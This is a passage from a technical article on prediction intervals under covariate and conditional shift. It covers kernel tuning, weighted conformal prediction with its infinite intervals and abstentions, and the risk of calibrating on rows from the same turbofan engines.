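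where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length-scale. At a distance of 1, the standard deviation is 80% of its original value if ℓ = 1, but only 20% if ℓ = 5. The second interval is a quarter as wide, although nobody has observed anything new at x.

In the naval data, the intervals from the Gaussian process with this default kernel covered every test case under the hard shift, but they were twice as wide as the range of the response, which makes them useless. Tuning replaced the kernel with one that allows rougher functions, and coverage fell to 80%, with intervals still 1.4 times the range. In the energy data, the same kind of replacement raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

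The ensemble of networks gives wider intervals where its members' predictions differ more. Under the hard shift, the width still had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of the error, so it was a good guide to which predictions were riskier. But the intervals covered only 60% of the responses on average. If the errors were normal and centred on the predictions, intervals with 60% coverage would have to be 2.3 times as wide to reach 95%.

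An engineer could estimate such a factor from a few responses in the new region. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor estimated from the training data would work. Split conformal prediction gives every input the same interval width, so no factor could make the width informative.

### Tuning gains that do not carry over

To choose each method's settings, the researchers set aside a random 20% of the training cases, or of the engines in the turbofan data. They fitted several candidate settings, including the default, to the rest and used the Winkler score to compare them on the cases set aside. For a 95% interval, this score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the response falls outside it, so lower scores are better. An interval 10 units wide scores 10 if it contains the response and 50 if the response is 1 unit beyond its end. They then refitted the best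 candidate to all the training cases and compared it with the default on the test data.

| Condition | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Share of runs in which tuning beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.33 | 59% |
| Overlapping shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Each row covers 280 combinations of method, dataset and seed. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the last correlation would be about 0.04 ± 0.12. The real uncertainty is larger because seeds share datasets.

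This tuning used a single hold-out set, not K-fold cross-validation. Averaging over K folds would make the choice of settings less noisy, but noise does not explain the low correlation under the hard shift, because the same fitted models and validation scores gave some indication of which settings would do better under the random split, where the new cases came from the training range. K-fold cross-validation would also give little indication of which settings would do better outside that range, since none of its folds could contain a building with 40% glazing.

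Tuning still had an effect under the hard shift, despite the near-zero correlation. Changing the kernel made the Winkler score of the conformal Gaussian process 419% worse on the naval data and 60% better on the energy data, and the validation cases could not show whether the change would help or hurt.

Holding out the edge of the training data might be a better test, for example by fitting to buildings with less than 25% glazing and validating on those with 25%. Lawal and colleagues did not try this. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (2022) used a related approach, in which each fold was a separate cluster of inputs. In many of its problems, linear models with a single input extrapolated about as well as random forests and neural networks with hundreds of inputs.

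### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal intervals can allow for a covariate shift in the same way as a cross-validation score, by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the method. In its split version, the analyst starts with a fitted model and n calibration cases that played no part in the fit:

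1. Record the absolute residual Rᵢ and the importance weight w(xᵢ) of each calibration case.
2. For a new input x, add up all the weights, including w(x). Give each residual Rᵢ a share of w(xᵢ) divided by this total.
3. Give the new case's own share, w(x) divided by the total, to a residual of infinity. This stands in for the new residual, which is still unknown.
4. Find the smallest residual r for which the residuals up to r have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The interval is the prediction plus or minus r.

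To see why this works, suppose we know all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. Without a shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. With a covariate shift, the probability is proportional to w(xᵢ), so the new residual is a random draw from the weighted residuals and is at or below their 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the new residual with infinity can only raise the quantile, so the bound still holds.

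The guarantee requires the same assumptions as the weighted cross-validation score, and it is only marginal, meaning that it covers the average over inputs and not each input. When regions A and B swap their shares, a large calibration set gives intervals of about ±5.7 in both regions. These intervals cover nearly all responses in A and 94% of those in B, or 95% overall.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal intervals covered an average of 90.2% of test cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, weighting raised average coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier.

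The same idea works with leave-one-out residuals. In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) added importance weights to the jackknife+ and proved that it still guarantees at least 1 − 2α coverage under a known covariate shift. They also reversed the calculation to estimate the probability that a particular prediction is within a chosen tolerance. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) objected that a marginal guarantee does not justify a probability for one input, and averaged the estimates over many new inputs instead. In their simulations, the unweighted estimates became too optimistic as the shift grew, while the weighted ones remained conservative on average but varied more.

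### When the interval is infinite

If the new case's own share exceeds α, the finite residuals can never add up to 1 − α, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval therefore requires

w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) ≥ 19 w(x).

With 90 calibration cases from A weighted 1/9 each and 10 from B weighted 9 each, the weights add up to 100. A new case from B also has a weight of 9, and its interval is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 171. Its interval is therefore infinite, even though the weights are exactly right. Because the weights average 1, the analyst needs about 171 calibration cases to get a finite interval in B.

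Leaving out the infinite residual would avoid this but lose the guarantee. In an example from Pournaderi (2026), *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, with ten equally weighted calibration cases, a nominal 90% interval would then cover only 82% of new responses. A better way of measuring residuals is not always enough either. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, found the rule with the shortest expected length among all those that have the guarantee for every distribution with the required weighted symmetry, and even that rule can have an infinite expected length.

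Finite intervals also become less dependable as the weights become more unequal. Pournaderi's formula gives the standard deviation, across calibration sets of 1,000 cases, of the true coverage of a nominal 95% interval. This is about 2.1 percentage points after the reversal of A and B, compared with 0.7 without a shift.

Lawal and colleagues applied the weights to conformalised quantile regression and counted each infinite interval as an abstention, or no prediction. The table shows how often this happened.

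| Dataset | Effective sample size, overlapping shift | Abstentions, overlapping shift | Abstentions, hard shift | Coverage of finite intervals, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 68% | 95% |

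Under the overlapping shift, the method abstained mainly on the small datasets. Errors in the estimated weights don't explain this, because on the six datasets where the researchers could calculate the true weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases with the true weights and 26% with the estimated weights. Even with equal weights, the method needs 19 calibration cases. The yacht data had only about 30 under the random split, so the method abstained on 31% of cases even without a shift.

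Under the hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining is the right response there, because the calibration cases contain no information about errors in the new region. But the engineer still has to handle those cases, for instance by taking a new measurement or using a larger safety margin. The few finite intervals were not always reliable. On the concrete dataset, they covered only 67% of the responses, although each run produced only about eight of them.

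Effective sample size alone would not have predicted these abstentions. For the energy data, it was higher under the hard shift (47) than under the overlapping shift, yet every interval under the hard shift was infinite. Effective sample size is calculated from the weights of the calibration cases only, while whether an interval is finite also depends on the weight of the new case.

A conditional shift is harder to notice because it can leave the weights unchanged. The method then gives finite intervals that do not reveal the shift. In the turbofan and air-quality data, these intervals happened to cover 97% and 95% of the responses, but no theorem guarantees such coverage.

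Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a bound that allows for conditional shift. It uses weights fixed in advance, for example larger ones for recent cases. If the cases are independent, coverage falls by at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distance between each old case's distribution and the new one's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.02 for every case, a nominal 95% interval still has at least 91% coverage. The bound suits gradual drift but is of little use for a fault that no earlier engine had. Without new responses, the analyst cannot check how large the distance is.

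### Calibrating on whole engines

Conformal intervals can have too little coverage even without a shift if the calibration cases are not independent of the training cases. The turbofan data contain many rows from each engine, one per operating cycle. In the main benchmark, Lawal and colleagues put all the rows from an engine in either the fitting set or the calibration set. They repeated the analysis with calibration rows drawn at random, so most engines contributed to both sets. They tested both versions on new engines under the random split.

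| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, random rows | Worst subgroup, whole engines | Worst subgroup, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |
| Weighted conformal | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% |

The model has already learned from other cycles of the same engines, so it predicts the random calibration rows better than it predicts a new engine. The calibration residuals are therefore too small, and the intervals were roughly 10% to 30% narrower. An engineer who saw only the widths would prefer the intervals with worse coverage. The subgroups are bands of remaining life. Reported coverage fell by up to 12 points near the end of an engine's life, when maintenance decisions matter most.

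This is the same mistake as putting recordings from one person in both the training and test sets. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extended conformal prediction and the jackknife+ to repeated measurements by assuming hierarchical exchangeability, which accounts for the groups. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also allows for a new group from which the analyst already has some observations, such as an engine that has been running for a while.
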